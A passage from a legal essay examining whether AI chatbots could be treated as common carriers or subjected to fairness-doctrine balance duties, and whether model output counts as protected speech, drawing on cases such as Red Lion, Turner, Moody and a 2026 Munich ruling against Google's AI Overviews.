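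While the FCC kept changing its rules for internet providers, some conservatives began arguing that the duty to serve should also cover the services people reach through them. Justice Clarence Thomas made this argument in 2021 in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*, a dispute over Donald Trump blocking critics on Twitter. The case had become moot because Trump had left office and Twitter had removed his account. Thomas observed that Trump had kept a few people from replying, whereas Twitter had cut Trump off from everyone. To Thomas, the largest platforms looked a lot like railroads and toll bridges, which people can avoid only in unrealistic ways, such as swimming the Charles River.

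Eugene Volokh's *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* developed a more careful version the same year. Volokh argued that a legislature could stop platforms from excluding posts because of their viewpoint, since a company has no general First Amendment right to refuse to host other people's speech. Volokh did not say that platforms were already carriers.

Volokh later co-wrote the defence of AI output as protected speech. The two positions are more compatible than they might seem, because hosting a stranger's post is different from composing an answer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) mentions that Volokh and Don Falk had also argued, in a 2012 paper that Google commissioned, that Google has a First Amendment right to choose its search results.

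Judge Andrew Oldham relied on the common carrier tradition in 2022 when the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's law against viewpoint discrimination by platforms. He traced it from ferries to telephone lines and saw no reason not to extend it to social media. Neither of the other two judges joined this part of his opinion. One considered it unnecessary and the other disagreed with it. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside in *Moody* without directly discussing common carriage. Bhagwat reasons that the majority implicitly rejected the theory, at least for feeds, by recognising the platforms' editorial rights.

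Supporters also argue that platforms have already received a benefit in exchange for a duty to serve. Adam Candeub, a law professor whose work Thomas cited, points to Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Bhagwat's reply seems decisive. The same law protects platforms when they remove posts they consider offensive, so Congress can hardly have offered the shield in exchange for a promise to leave everything up.

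In June 2021 Dave Yost, then Ohio's attorney general, asked a court to declare Google Search a common carrier, arguing that Google favoured its own products in the results. The judge let the claim go forward in 2022 (Ohio Attorney General, *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit*, 2022). Google won in 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. According to Jones Day (2025), which represented Google, the trial court did not need to rule on the First Amendment question.

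On 8 June 2026 the Ohio Court of Appeals affirmed the decision. Judge Andrew King separated a search into the query and the results. The user writes the query, and Google might conceivably owe a duty to accept it unaltered. But Ohio's complaint was about the results, and King found that Google makes those itself by selecting, ranking and arranging. He called this "curation and synthesis, not carriage", and added that carriers "do not create the cargo they transport".

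King also noted that carrier law mostly regulates prices and that users pay nothing for a search. A court ordering equal treatment would therefore have to regulate the content and order of the results, which would raise First Amendment problems. He left any broader response to the legislature.

Goldman's *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)* suggests that someone may now bring the same claim over Google's AI answers. King's point about cargo would be even stronger for AI answers, since search results at least point to pages other people wrote. His point about price would be weaker for much of the AI business. Many users pay a monthly fee and developers pay for what they use, so a court or agency would have rates to review.

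### Proposals that name AI

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), the most detailed proposal, would apply a version of net neutrality to companies that sell developers access to their models. It would not regulate the content of the models' answers. Its main example is Windsurf, a coding assistant that relied heavily on Claude. In the spring of 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic, which sells its own coding assistant, gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would cut off direct access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase.

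Under Ramzanali and Rajan's rule, a provider could not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. It could still charge more for faster service and refuse customers involved in crime, fraud or security threats. Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass the rule, because the Federal Trade Commission would face a lawsuit if it tried and antitrust cases would have to proceed company by company.

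Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 rules, has since joined the campaign. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) compare model providers with railroads and telephone companies. They acknowledge that the European Commission recently decided not to extend its main law on digital gatekeepers to generative AI.

Other proposals go further. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) adds rate regulation to nondiscrimination and open access. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, compares AI models with electricity supply. *LLMs should be common carriers*, a 2026 post by the blogger vrypan, would let companies charge what they like but give customers the right to use the output for any lawful purpose, including distillation,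 which means training a competing model on the answers. AI companies would presumably fight this harder than any other proposal here.

Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on a related problem, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Its full title includes the words "Nondiscriminatory Transfer". FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes an earlier draft. That draft would have required online services with more than 50 million US users a month, including AI services, to let users have a rival company's AI agent manage their accounts, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms.

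Reid's article predates these AI proposals, but its main criticism applies to several of them. Reid argues that people who invoke common carriage tend to conflate which companies are carriers, what carriers must do, and whether the First Amendment allows it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Telegraph companies, telephone companies and internet providers have all had different duties, so calling an AI company a carrier does little to determine what it would have to do. The label also doesn't change the constitutional analysis much. Thomas himself wrote in 1996 that calling a set of rules a common carrier scheme "has no real First Amendment consequences".

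Jacobin's comparison with electricity and the title of vrypan's post are both open to this criticism. Ramzanali and Rajan largely avoid it because they say which companies they mean and which conduct they would ban. Their proposal also avoids most of the First Amendment difficulty by regulating only one of an AI company's activities. It helps to consider developers' access, users' access, and the content of the answers separately.

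### Access for developers

A duty to serve developers would closely resemble the older carrier duties. A regulator could compare contracts, prices and response times without reading any of the model's answers. Refusing Windsurf for the reason Kaplan gave would probably break the rule, since it amounted to refusing a customer for getting too close to a competitor. Anthropic also said it had to save its limited capacity for lasting partnerships. A regulator could test that by checking whether similar customers kept their access. The FCC handled the same kind of dispute case by case under net neutrality, which allowed "reasonable network management".

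It is less clear whether developers need the protection. Some of Windsurf's users left after the cut-off, but the product now offers more than 20 models from various companies. Critics of the proposal argue that no provider can exploit its customers for long when a rival may release a better model at any time. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still hurt a start-up, especially if each leader uses its few months in the lead to take over the market for applications. That is plausible, but one cut-off and a deal that fell through are weak evidence for regulating an industry.

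Access for developers also matters for political speech. A Catholic diocese and an abortion-rights group can each build a chatbot on the same model only if the model's owner agrees to serve both. A duty to serve would stop the owner from dropping one of them over its views. People could then choose among openly partisan services, and no official would have to decide which answers are balanced.

The company could object, with some merit, that it doesn't want its model producing propaganda, since the model would still be composing the words. But a rule about whom the company must sell to wouldn't change what its own chatbot says, and readers would be more likely to attribute the diocese's answers to the diocese. A court would probably find such a rule easier to uphold than an order to change what ChatGPT tells everybody.

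### Access for users

Telephone cases are relevant because companies sometimes refused to serve people they disapproved of. In 1949 a federal court said a company could not reasonably refuse a telephone to a "person of bad character" but could refuse to let one be used for crime. In 1955 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled against Southern Bell, which had denied May Pike a telephone on the pretext that Louis Pike ran a bar for Black customers. Courts did let companies disconnect illegal bookmakers, which the law sometimes required.

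The same distinction would work for chatbot accounts. An AI company could close an account for fraud but not because its owner was an unpopular activist. It could charge more for a better model but could not give Republicans a worse one at the same price. Someone could check this by opening accounts that differ only in the user's apparent politics and sending identical requests from each.

Refusals of particular requests are harder to classify. AI companies decline many lawful requests, and their behaviour specifications explain some of the reasons. A telephone company cannot disconnect a caller for telling a cruel joke, so a strict carrier duty would seem to require a model to write one. The law would then be dictating what the company composes rather than protecting the user's access to a service.

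### The content of answers

A carrier's duty not to alter a message fits some uses of a chatbot. Suppose a user has written a speech against immigration and asks a model to translate it or correct the spelling. Because the message is the user's own, a law could forbid the company to soften it. Anyone who could read both versions could check whether the company had complied. Under current federal law, this would still be an information service because the model transforms the text, but a new statute could treat it differently.

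The duty is less clear when the user chooses a side and leaves the writing to the model. A legislature might require a company whose model will argue for an abortion ban to also let it argue against one. The company could comply by refusing both requests, which would leave users worse off. If it had to accept both, its model would be writing arguments that the company might find repugnant, whereas telephone companies have only had to carry what callers say.

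A user who asks an open question such as "Should abortion be legal?" has expressed no opinion for the company to pass on unchanged. There is also no unaltered version of the model to go back to, so the law would need some other standard for the answer.

Candeub has proposed a general rule against discrimination for search engines and social media, with exceptions for valid business or technical reasons. Reid asks what that would mean in practice, since a search engine might "block" a page by deleting it or by ranking it so low that nobody finds it. A chatbot might do the equivalent by writing three strong paragraphs for one side and a weak one for the other. An official would have to decide how good each paragraph should have been before calling that discrimination, so the rule would impose a duty of balance rather than a duty to carry.

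Carrier status would also bring the wrong kind of protection. Western Union could fairly disclaim liability for a libellous telegram because a customer wrote it. Suppose a chatbot falsely told an employer that a job applicant had been convicted of fraud. If the same immunity covered the chatbot's answers, the company behind it would owe the applicant nothing, and there would be no other author to sue.

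## The case that dominant AI services owe the public balance, as broadcasters did

Carrier law has no standard for a fair answer, but broadcasting law once had one, the fairness doctrine. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969 and has never overruled that decision, so anyone who wants a law requiring ChatGPT to be fair to both sides of the abortion debate would naturally start with it. But the Court tied its reasoning to the radio spectrum and has since refused to extend it to cable television or the internet.

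### How the Court justified the duty

In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), a station had refused free reply time to a writer attacked on one of its programmes. Broadcasters argued that the First Amendment let them air whatever they liked on their frequencies and keep everyone else off. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument without dissent, in an opinion by Justice Byron White.

White began with the physical limits of radio. Stations interfere with each other, so the government has to license a few applicants and turn the rest away. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are only 10 frequencies, 90 of them will go without a licence. White concluded that the ten who get one have no better constitutional right to the airwaves than the rest.

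The government could therefore attach conditions to the licence. It could even have made several people share each frequency, each using it for part of the day or week. Making a station give up a little time for a reply was mild by comparison. White described the station as a "proxy or fiduciary", someone who holds something for others' benefit, with a duty to present views that would otherwise never get on the air.

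White then argued that the public's right to receive a suitable range of political and other ideas came before the broadcaster's right. A private licensee who monopolised a frequency could defeat the purpose of the First Amendment much as a government could. White found "no sanctuary in the First Amendment for unlimited private censorship" in a medium not open to all.

The broadcasters' first practical objection was that stations would avoid controversy to escape the duty. White called this speculative, but said the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage. Their second was that frequencies were no longer scarce. White answered that commercial stations or applicants had claimed 84 of the 85 television channels set aside for them in the ten largest markets. Existing stations also had loyal audiences and network contracts, and the government had given them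 this head start by picking them first.

White's argument in *Red Lion* depends on the steps about licences, which people who quote the case on the rights of listeners often leave out. He did not hold that the audience's interest justifies a balance duty for every powerful speaker. In a footnote he expressly put aside the theory that Congress may, even without scarcity, curb private owners who "sit astride the channels of communication" to the public, and advocates of balanced AI need almost exactly that theory.

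### How later cases confined it

In *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), the Committee and a group of business executives opposed to the Vietnam War wanted to force broadcasters to sell them airtime for political messages. The Supreme Court held that stations could refuse. The public's right to hear a range of views did not give any particular person a right to go on air, and the justices worried that requiring this would give officials more control over what stations discussed.

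In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court went further in the broadcasters' favour and struck down Congress's ban on editorials by public stations that took federal grants. A licence could justify requiring a station to add other people's views, but not stopping it from broadcasting its own.

The Court did not reject the scarcity argument in that case, though some accounts suggest it did. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, quotes the line that "the scarcity doctrine is obsolete" as if it were the Court's own conclusion. The justices were describing what critics said, and they declined to act on that criticism.

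*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) is a more direct obstacle to a balance requirement for AI services. The Court struck down a federal ban on making indecent material available to minors online. It found that the reasons for regulating broadcasters more strictly, including scarce frequencies and a long history of government supervision, did not apply to the internet. Chatbots reach users over the internet, so a court would probably start from *Reno* rather than *Red Lion*.

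### Cable television and the bottleneck

Cable television is a better precedent for advocates of an AI duty, though it supports a duty to carry others' content rather than a duty to be balanced. Congress's 1992 "must-carry" rules required larger cable systems to set aside up to a third of their channels for local commercial stations that asked to be carried.

The government first tried to defend these rules under *Red Lion*. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), Justice Anthony Kennedy refused to apply it, because cable systems had no interference and might soon have room for almost unlimited channels. The government then argued that broadcasting law was really based on market failure, and that cable's market had failed too. Kennedy rejected this as well, because broadcasting law rested on physical limits and merely asserting that a market for speech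 had failed did not lower the constitutional standard. This is a problem for the AI argument, which is mostly economic.

Kennedy nevertheless applied only intermediate scrutiny to must-carry, for two main reasons. First, the rules did not depend on what anyone said. Every full-power local station qualified, whether religious or secular, English or Spanish. Second, cable companies controlled a bottleneck. Congress had found that most subscribers had no practical way to receive broadcasts except through the cable, so a company could "silence the voice of competing speakers with a mere flick of the switch". It had a motive to do so because it competed with those stations for advertising. Kennedy contrasted this with a newspaper, which cannot stop readers from buying another paper even if it has a local monopoly.

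According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued for four justices that the rules were not neutral because they necessarily depended on content, even if they did not favour a viewpoint. The majority still wanted proof that broadcasters were in danger, so it sent the case back. Three years later, with a fuller record, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the rules served important interests without burdening too much speech.

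### An argument for AI that nobody has fully made

No scholar seems to have argued in full that dominant AI companies owe the public a duty of balance under *Red Lion* or *Turner*. Several have made parts of the argument, mostly about social media, and usually without proposing such a duty.

In *User Data as Public Resource*, Napoli offers a substitute for the broadcast licence. He argues that because platforms make their money from huge collections of data about the public, they owe the public something in return, as stations do for the airwaves. But in CJR's *Lessons for social media from the Fairness Doctrine* (2020), he concedes that this would require a new understanding of who owns such data, which the United States shows no sign of adopting. He also opposes a fairness doctrine for platforms on principle, because it would make them present falsehoods alongside the truth.

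The law professor Cass Sunstein suggested in his 2001 book *Republic.com* that the law might require partisan websites to link to opposing ones, but he later withdrew the idea. Jack Balkin, writing for the Hoover Institution, thinks social media companies have obligations to the public, which he would pursue through competition law and duties to protect users' privacy. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, wants courts to rebuild First Amendment doctrine to address concentrated power over communication, but accepts that current doctrine protects AI output and that most rules on content moderation would probably be struck down under it.

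A full argument could begin with the privacy of chatbot answers, which the broadcasting cases never had to consider. When a radio station attacks a politician, the politician's supporters can hear it and respond. A chatbot answers one person in private, so if it misdescribes a candidate's tax plan, the candidate doesn't find out and no rival can correct it. American free speech law generally relies on opponents to answer bad arguments, which they can't do if they never see them. The same slant might reach millions of people without public notice.

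An advocate could then point out that a few companies answer a large share of the public's questions, and that a newcomer needs far more money to train a competitive model than to start a website. In 1969, White did not think the mere possibility of new stations was enough to protect the audience, and the advocate could say the same about small AI developers that hardly anyone uses.

Finally, users have an interest in hearing more than one view, perhaps especially users whose only source is one chatbot. Kennedy called public access to many sources of information "a governmental purpose of the highest order". On this argument, a company that has become many people's main source on public questions would owe them a fair account of the main positions, though it could still give its own view.

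The point about privacy seems the most persuasive of these, because it identifies how competition between speakers fails even when there are plenty of them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Releases New Report on AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, also treats the one-to-one character of chatbots as a reason to allow more regulation, though to protect children rather than to ensure political balance. But privacy can also be a reason to oppose a balance rule, because officials checking whether private answers were balanced might have to read them, and many people would find that worse than the slant. Regulators could avoid this by asking the chatbot their own test questions, but they would then miss how it treats users whose views it has learned.

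### Licences, monopolies and listeners

The most obvious objection is that AI companies hold no licence. The government did not choose OpenAI over other applicants, and nobody has to stay silent so that Claude can answer. Zhang recounts that Coase made a more general criticism of the reasoning later used in *Red Lion* as early as 1959, arguing that almost every resource is scarce in the economic sense, including the ones newspapers need.

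Supporters could adapt Napoli's argument by pointing out that AI companies train their models on text the public wrote. But one company's use of a web page doesn't stop another from using it, whereas a station's use of a frequency keeps others off it. Conversations with users are a closer match to a frequency because a company can keep them from its rivals. Even so, the company collected them through its own service, without a government license.

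Coase's point that scarcity never distinguished radio from print doesn't necessarily help the AI companies, because a court could conclude from it that government may regulate both more freely. American courts have instead kept *Red Lion* for broadcasting and given newer media roughly the same freedom as print.

*Tornillo* is also a problem for this argument, because the Court there rejected Florida's case, which was largely about newspaper monopolies. *Turner* partly answers this, since Kennedy distinguished a company that can block other speakers from one that is merely popular. But an ordinary chatbot looks more like the newspaper, because someone who distrusts ChatGPT can open Claude or read a newspaper instead. Zhang argues that competition among chatbots, together with competition from other sources, can correct much bias and misinformation without rules on content.

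That is less convincing if people don't know they are missing anything. A cable subscriber could notice that Channel 5 had disappeared, but an answer that leaves out a serious argument can look complete. Still, this is a reason to worry about users' habits, whereas the Court based its bottleneck reasoning on physical control. *Turner* would better fit an assistant that is built into a phone, reads the news for the phone's owner and selects which sources to mention, particularly if the owner could not easily replace it.

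Listeners' rights are also less useful to supporters than they first appear. Supporters want government to widen what the audience hears, but opponents also claim to speak for the audience when they argue that government should leave it alone. EFF and its co-signatories treat users' receipt of AI output as protected in its own right, which gives them another argument against federal rules on accuracy. Barthold takes the same position in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, saying that "attacks on AI-generated speech are attacks on you".

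The current Court would probably favour the second position. Mei describes a shift since the 1970s from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editors' autonomy, and the language of the cases fits this account. In *Red Lion*, Justice White wanted to stop private licensees from monopolising the marketplace of ideas. In *Moody*, according to Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained*, the majority did not accept "improving, or better balancing, the marketplace of ideas" as a reason to override private speakers. *Red Lion* remains an exception for broadcasters, and a court would need a strong reason to create another.

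### What *Turner* would demand of an AI rule

A legislature could try to follow the cable precedent instead of the broadcasting one, but must-carry is very different from a duty to balance chatbot answers.

| What mattered in *Turner* | Cable must-carry | Duty to balance chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to content | Every full-power local station qualified | An official would have to judge what each answer says |
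| The company's own speech | Cable companies did not have to change their own messages | The company's model would have to write the added views |
| Purpose | To keep free local television alive and competition fair | To correct political slant |
| Companies covered | Almost all cable systems; only those with fewer than 300 subscribers were exempt | Perhaps three or four companies |

The last row creates a difficulty for a balance duty. Kennedy was less suspicious of must-carry because it covered nearly the whole industry, and the Court had earlier struck down taxes that fell on only a few publications. But the case for a balance duty depends on dominance, so the law would have to single out the dominant companies. Its drafters would need to show that they chose those companies because of their position, not because they disliked the companies' politics.

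They would also need better evidence than Congress first had for cable. The government relied on a survey in which about 20 percent of cable systems reported having dropped or refused a local station at least once. Kennedy wanted to know how long the stations had stayed off and whether any had gone bankrupt or lost serious revenue. For AI, they would need evidence that users of a slanted chatbot don't encounter other views and that the rule would change this. A test showing that a model leans left or right would be only the first step.

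A rule closer to must-carry might require any widely used assistant to let users call up a rival company's answer beside its own, clearly labelled. The rule would have to cover every topic, from gardening to abortion, because otherwise an official would have to decide which questions were political. The company would not have to write anything it disagreed with, and the government could defend the rule as a way to promote competition. The government would still need to show a bottleneck, which would be easier for a built-in assistant than for one that people use through a website.

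Such a rule would also address a concern that White took from John Stuart Mill, who thought people should hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", and not only from their own teachers. White cited this in support of letting people reply on air themselves. A model that writes both sides of the abortion debate is like Mill's teacher, however fairly it presents them. A rival's model doesn't believe anything in Mill's sense either, so links to campaigners on each side would come closer to Mill's idea. But someone would have to choose the campaigners, and a rule requiring the company to find one from each side would no longer be neutral about what they say.

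## The case that a model's output is a product's behaviour and not protected speech

Mill wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them. Some legal scholars think that nobody believes, or even means, what a chatbot writes. If they are right, the companies are claiming First Amendment protection for speech that has no speaker. A behaviour specification would then be an engineering document, like a carmaker's requirements for its brakes, and governments would have much more freedom to regulate what the chatbot writes.

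The claim that a chatbot's answers aren't speech goes further than saying that companies should pay for the harm their chatbots do. Newspapers have full First Amendment protection and still lose libel suits, though the Constitution makes those suits hard to win. A politician must prove that the newspaper knew its story was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and even a private person usually has to show carelessness. People who think a chatbot's answers are speech that may carry liability accept these limits. Those who say the answers aren't speech would let courts apply the ordinary law on negligence and defective products instead.

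The two positions also differ on whether the government can require balance in what chatbots say. A libel judgment against a newspaper gives the government no power over what the paper prints about tariffs. If chatbot answers are speech, liability for false answers likewise gives the government no power over what chatbots say about tariffs.

### Why there may be no speaker

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) makes the case in the most detail. Salib, a law professor, wants legislatures to be able to pass safety laws, such as limits on models that explain how to make chemical weapons, and fears that courts would strike down the most effective ones if a model's answers were protected speech.

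Salib starts by comparing language models with video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech since 2011. In *Papers, Please*, the player is a border inspector in a totalitarian state. The game's designer wants to express a view of such states, and takes care that its random events don't contradict that view. The developer of a language model wants nearly the opposite, a system that can write about anything. GPT-4 could describe how the western corn rootworm mates, though probably nobody at OpenAI knew. Claude told Salib that its favourite Beatle was Paul. Even if everyone at Anthropic preferred George, they wouldn't consider that answer a fault, whereas the game's designer would want to fix a scene that praised the dictatorship.

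Salib also doubts that developers could make a model express their own thoughts if they tried. No engineer can predict a trained model's next answer by reading its internal numbers. Post-training can instil general values, but Salib compares this to raising a child. A mother teaches her child to be kind, and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer". The mother may not like Aunt Jennifer, and nobody would mistake the child's remark for hers.

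On this account, the output isn't the speech of the model, its users or the company either. US courts don't recognise constitutional rights in machines or animals, and in 1983 a federal appeals court refused them to a talking cat. Users ask a question because they want something they haven't already thought of, so the answer isn't their speech. A company has speech rights only because the people in it do, so if none of them is speaking through the model, neither is the company.

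Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, also conclude that a model's output isn't protected speech, because nobody intends to communicate it. They compare a model's answers to a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor, which isn't speech, unlike a black armband worn to protest a war. Dan Burk, a legal scholar they quote, thinks that readers supply all the meaning in such text. Some of their supporting claims are out of date, such as that generative AI cannot make significant innovations. But their argument doesn't depend on models being stupid, since nobody at the company may have meant to give even a brilliant answer.

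A third version uses a test called "speech certainty", under which, as the Columbia Journalism Review describes it, words are speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. Its proponents would exclude all output from algorithms trained by the standard method for language models. That seems too broad, because social media companies use trained algorithms to apply their content rules, and the test could remove much of the protection that *Moody* gave them.

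### Whether a specification supplies the intent

Salib's examples mostly concern subjects on which the company has no policy. But OpenAI and Anthropic have written down how they want their models to treat questions like "Should abortion be legal?", and would regard a lopsided answer as a failure. In that respect they resemble the game designer more than Salib allows. Their message is minimal, something like "here are the main positions, and you can decide", but it is a choice about how to present a public controversy.

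An article in Lawfare answers Burk and Salib with the familiar comparison of AI companies to newspaper publishers. A company's specification for its model is good evidence for this comparison, but it shows what the company intended for a whole class of answers, not for the particular sentence a user reads. Much of the dispute is about whether that general intent is enough. It was enough in *Moody*, but other people had written the posts in that case.

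Both sets of critics allow that some outputs might be speech. In a footnote, Atkinson and colleagues accept that an output may be speech if the developer directs the model to produce "a particular or distinct output", though an insignificant filter wouldn't count. A system prompt ordering a model to endorse a named candidate would presumably qualify, but it's less clear whether a general policy of even-handedness would.

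Salib separates rules about what a model may produce from rules about what a company may choose to post, including in its own chat interface. He largely leaves the second kind to the Florida and Texas social media cases, which were still pending at the time. A rule against releasing a model that can design chemical weapons clearly belongs to the first kind. A law about how ChatGPT must answer the public could well belong to the second, and then Salib's argument wouldn't settle the company's free speech objection.

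The comparison with a child has another weakness, which is that a model can't sue for itself. Salib imagines a web designer whom the law requires to make a site for a gay wedding, and points out that her parents couldn't sue on the theory that her work was their speech. But the designer herself could sue. If a model's developer has no claim, only the model's users could object.

### What courts have decided in Florida and Germany

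One of the first American rulings on whether a model's output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to an AI character on the company's service. In 2025 the company asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the case. *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum, 2026) quotes Conway as writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. She let claims for negligence and product liability go ahead.

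Conway did not go as far as ruling that the output was not speech. The parties had not yet gathered evidence about how the company shaped its characters, and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the characters' words. The parties settled in January 2026, so her order remains one trial judge's provisional view. Other suits against chatbot companies continue, and the state of Florida has sued OpenAI.

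A German court has gone further on responsibility, under quite different law. German judges weigh freedom of expression against other rights, which here included a company's right to its reputation. When someone typed a Munich publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with the search results, then answered "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious practices. It had confused the publisher with other firms. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

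On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google said it was only displaying what other people had written. The court held that the AI overview was Google's own statement, because it weighed and combined the sources in new words and added claims that none of them contained. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. It was liable even though users could have checked the links, since German law already holds magazines responsible for a false statement on the cover when readers could find the truth inside. The court also pointed out that the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites over something they had never said. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) observes that the theory of liability was unusual, although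 the falsehood was ordinary.

The court treated Google as the author of the words, as the editorial view would, but gave little weight to Google's own freedom of expression. This was partly because the accusation came from an algorithm and did not reflect anyone's conviction. The court also regarded AI search as mainly a commercial activity. Google was therefore responsible for the words as an author would be, but had much less protection. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since manufacturers are responsible for many products that express nothing.

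The order is interim, and Google said in June that it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition case. It thought that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and it declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

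### Whether users can object instead

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson responded to the objection that AI output has no speaker by arguing that users have their own right to receive information. Salib accepts this right but thinks it is weak when the speaker has no speech rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa under a statute aimed at advocates of world communism. The Supreme Court held that the Belgian had no First Amendment rights and that a "legitimate and bona fide" reason was enough to override the professors' wish to hear him. Two years later, in *Pell v. Procunier*, the Court let California bar journalists from face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. Salib would apply the same lenient standard to restrictions on AI output.

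Cass Sunstein objects that *Kleindienst* was really about immigration, where courts usually defer to the government. Salib replies that in 1945 the Court strongly protected a communist union organiser from deportation, and that organiser already lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. The reply is fair, but *Pell* was a prison case, and courts defer to prison officials too. The 1965 decision on foreign propaganda also fits Salib's account poorly. Salib explains it as a case about making dissidents identify themselves, but the Court based it on the readers' rights.

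Atkinson and colleagues argue that there is no right to receive a model's answers, because the answers aren't speech and a right to listen requires speech. But they would still have courts apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on those answers, since such restrictions may affect what users themselves later say.

Branum, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, has a more practical objection. If the law protects people's words but not a machine's, someone has to tell them apart. Suppose a campaign volunteer instructs an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and posting its own messages. It is unclear whether those messages are the volunteer's speech. Software for detecting AI text is unreliable, so platforms might make everyone prove they are human, which would make it harder to stay anonymous. This is a serious problem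 for a rule covering the whole internet, but it matters much less for a law about ChatGPT's answers, since everyone knows where those come from. Branum accepts that such a law need not raise the problem.

*A Free Speech Dilemma* (Mwafulirwa, 2026) proposes that courts look at the evidence in each case, such as how much of the training data people wrote and how far prompts shape the results. Under that approach, the "human link remains unbroken" for current chatbots. But a link to millions of authors doesn't show whose rights a law regulating chatbots' answers would violate.

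### Claiming the words and disclaiming the liability

Google has told business customers that suggestions from its Gemini model "don't represent Google's views, and should not be attributed to Google". The disclaimer makes sense as protection against liability, but it would be evidence against Google if the company later argued that a balance duty interfered with its own expression. Atkinson and colleagues found no large developer that had claimed its models' answers as its own speech.

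The conflict is sharpest under Section 230, the platforms' liability shield, which stops courts from treating a company as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. According to Branum, no court has decided whether a chatbot's answer can count as such information. The legislators who wrote the law have said it shouldn't.

A company that calls an answer its own expression has more or less conceded that nobody else supplied it. Calling the answer nobody's speech does not help much either, because the statute requires that another provider supplied it. The company's defence would be strongest for answers that quote or closely summarise a web page, or repeat what the user wrote. The Munich case shows how limited that defence might be, because the worst accusations rested on a link the model had invented.

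Social media companies have been able to claim both protections because other people write the posts and the company chooses among them. That position is now less secure. Brown discusses *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own "first-party speech" and allowed a lawsuit over them to proceed despite Section 230. Brown notes that the court may have been wrong, but if a company can lose its immunity for recommending someone else's video, the case for losing it is even clearer when the company's own model writes the text.

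Congress could also settle the matter. Senators introduced a bill in December 2025 to repeal Section 230 altogether, and some legislators want to exclude AI from Section 230's protection.

### How far government could dictate answers

A duty to give balanced answers would have a much better chance in court if a model's answers had no protected speaker, though how much better would depend on which version of that argument the court accepted.

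| How a court classifies the answer | Suit over a false statement about a politician | Law requiring balanced answers |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own speech | The politician must prove that the company knew of the falsehood or was reckless | Probably unconstitutional |
| Speech without a protected speaker, which users have some right to hear | The Constitution would probably not require that proof | Government needs a genuine and legitimate reason, but a rule favouring one viewpoint might still fail |
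| Product behaviour that is not speech | Ordinary rules on negligence or defective products | Government would face a weak form of intermediate scrutiny, or less |

Sunstein suggests that the government could not require a Magic Eight Ball, a fortune-telling toy, to answer "Yes" when asked whether a particular viewpoint is correct. Atkinson and colleagues dismiss the example because they can't see how a company would rig the toy that way. But a company can rig a chatbot in minutes by rewriting its system prompt, and a government could order it to. A legislature might first require models to give equal space to the two main parties' positions on tariffs. A later legislature might require every model to describe the tariffs as a success. If a model's output is not protected speech, the company would have no speech right of its own to invoke against either law.

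Salib does not want this outcome. Salib advises lawmakers to regulate factual accuracy and leave opinion alone, and doubts that *Kleindienst* would justify distorting what listeners can hear "in service of political orthodoxy". A duty to present two sides would not ban either one, but officials would still decide which views counted as sides. Salib also suggests treating AI as a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker. Courts would then ask whether the government could justify a law without relying on the content of the speech. A limit on weapons recipes passes because its purpose is to prevent deaths. A balance duty would be harder to justify because its whole purpose is to change the political content of answers.

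If only users had rights against such a law, much would depend on whether courts let companies assert those rights for them, as Conway did. Users would see only the answer the law required and could not easily know what the model would otherwise have written.

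## How the fairness doctrine was enforced, 1949 to 1987

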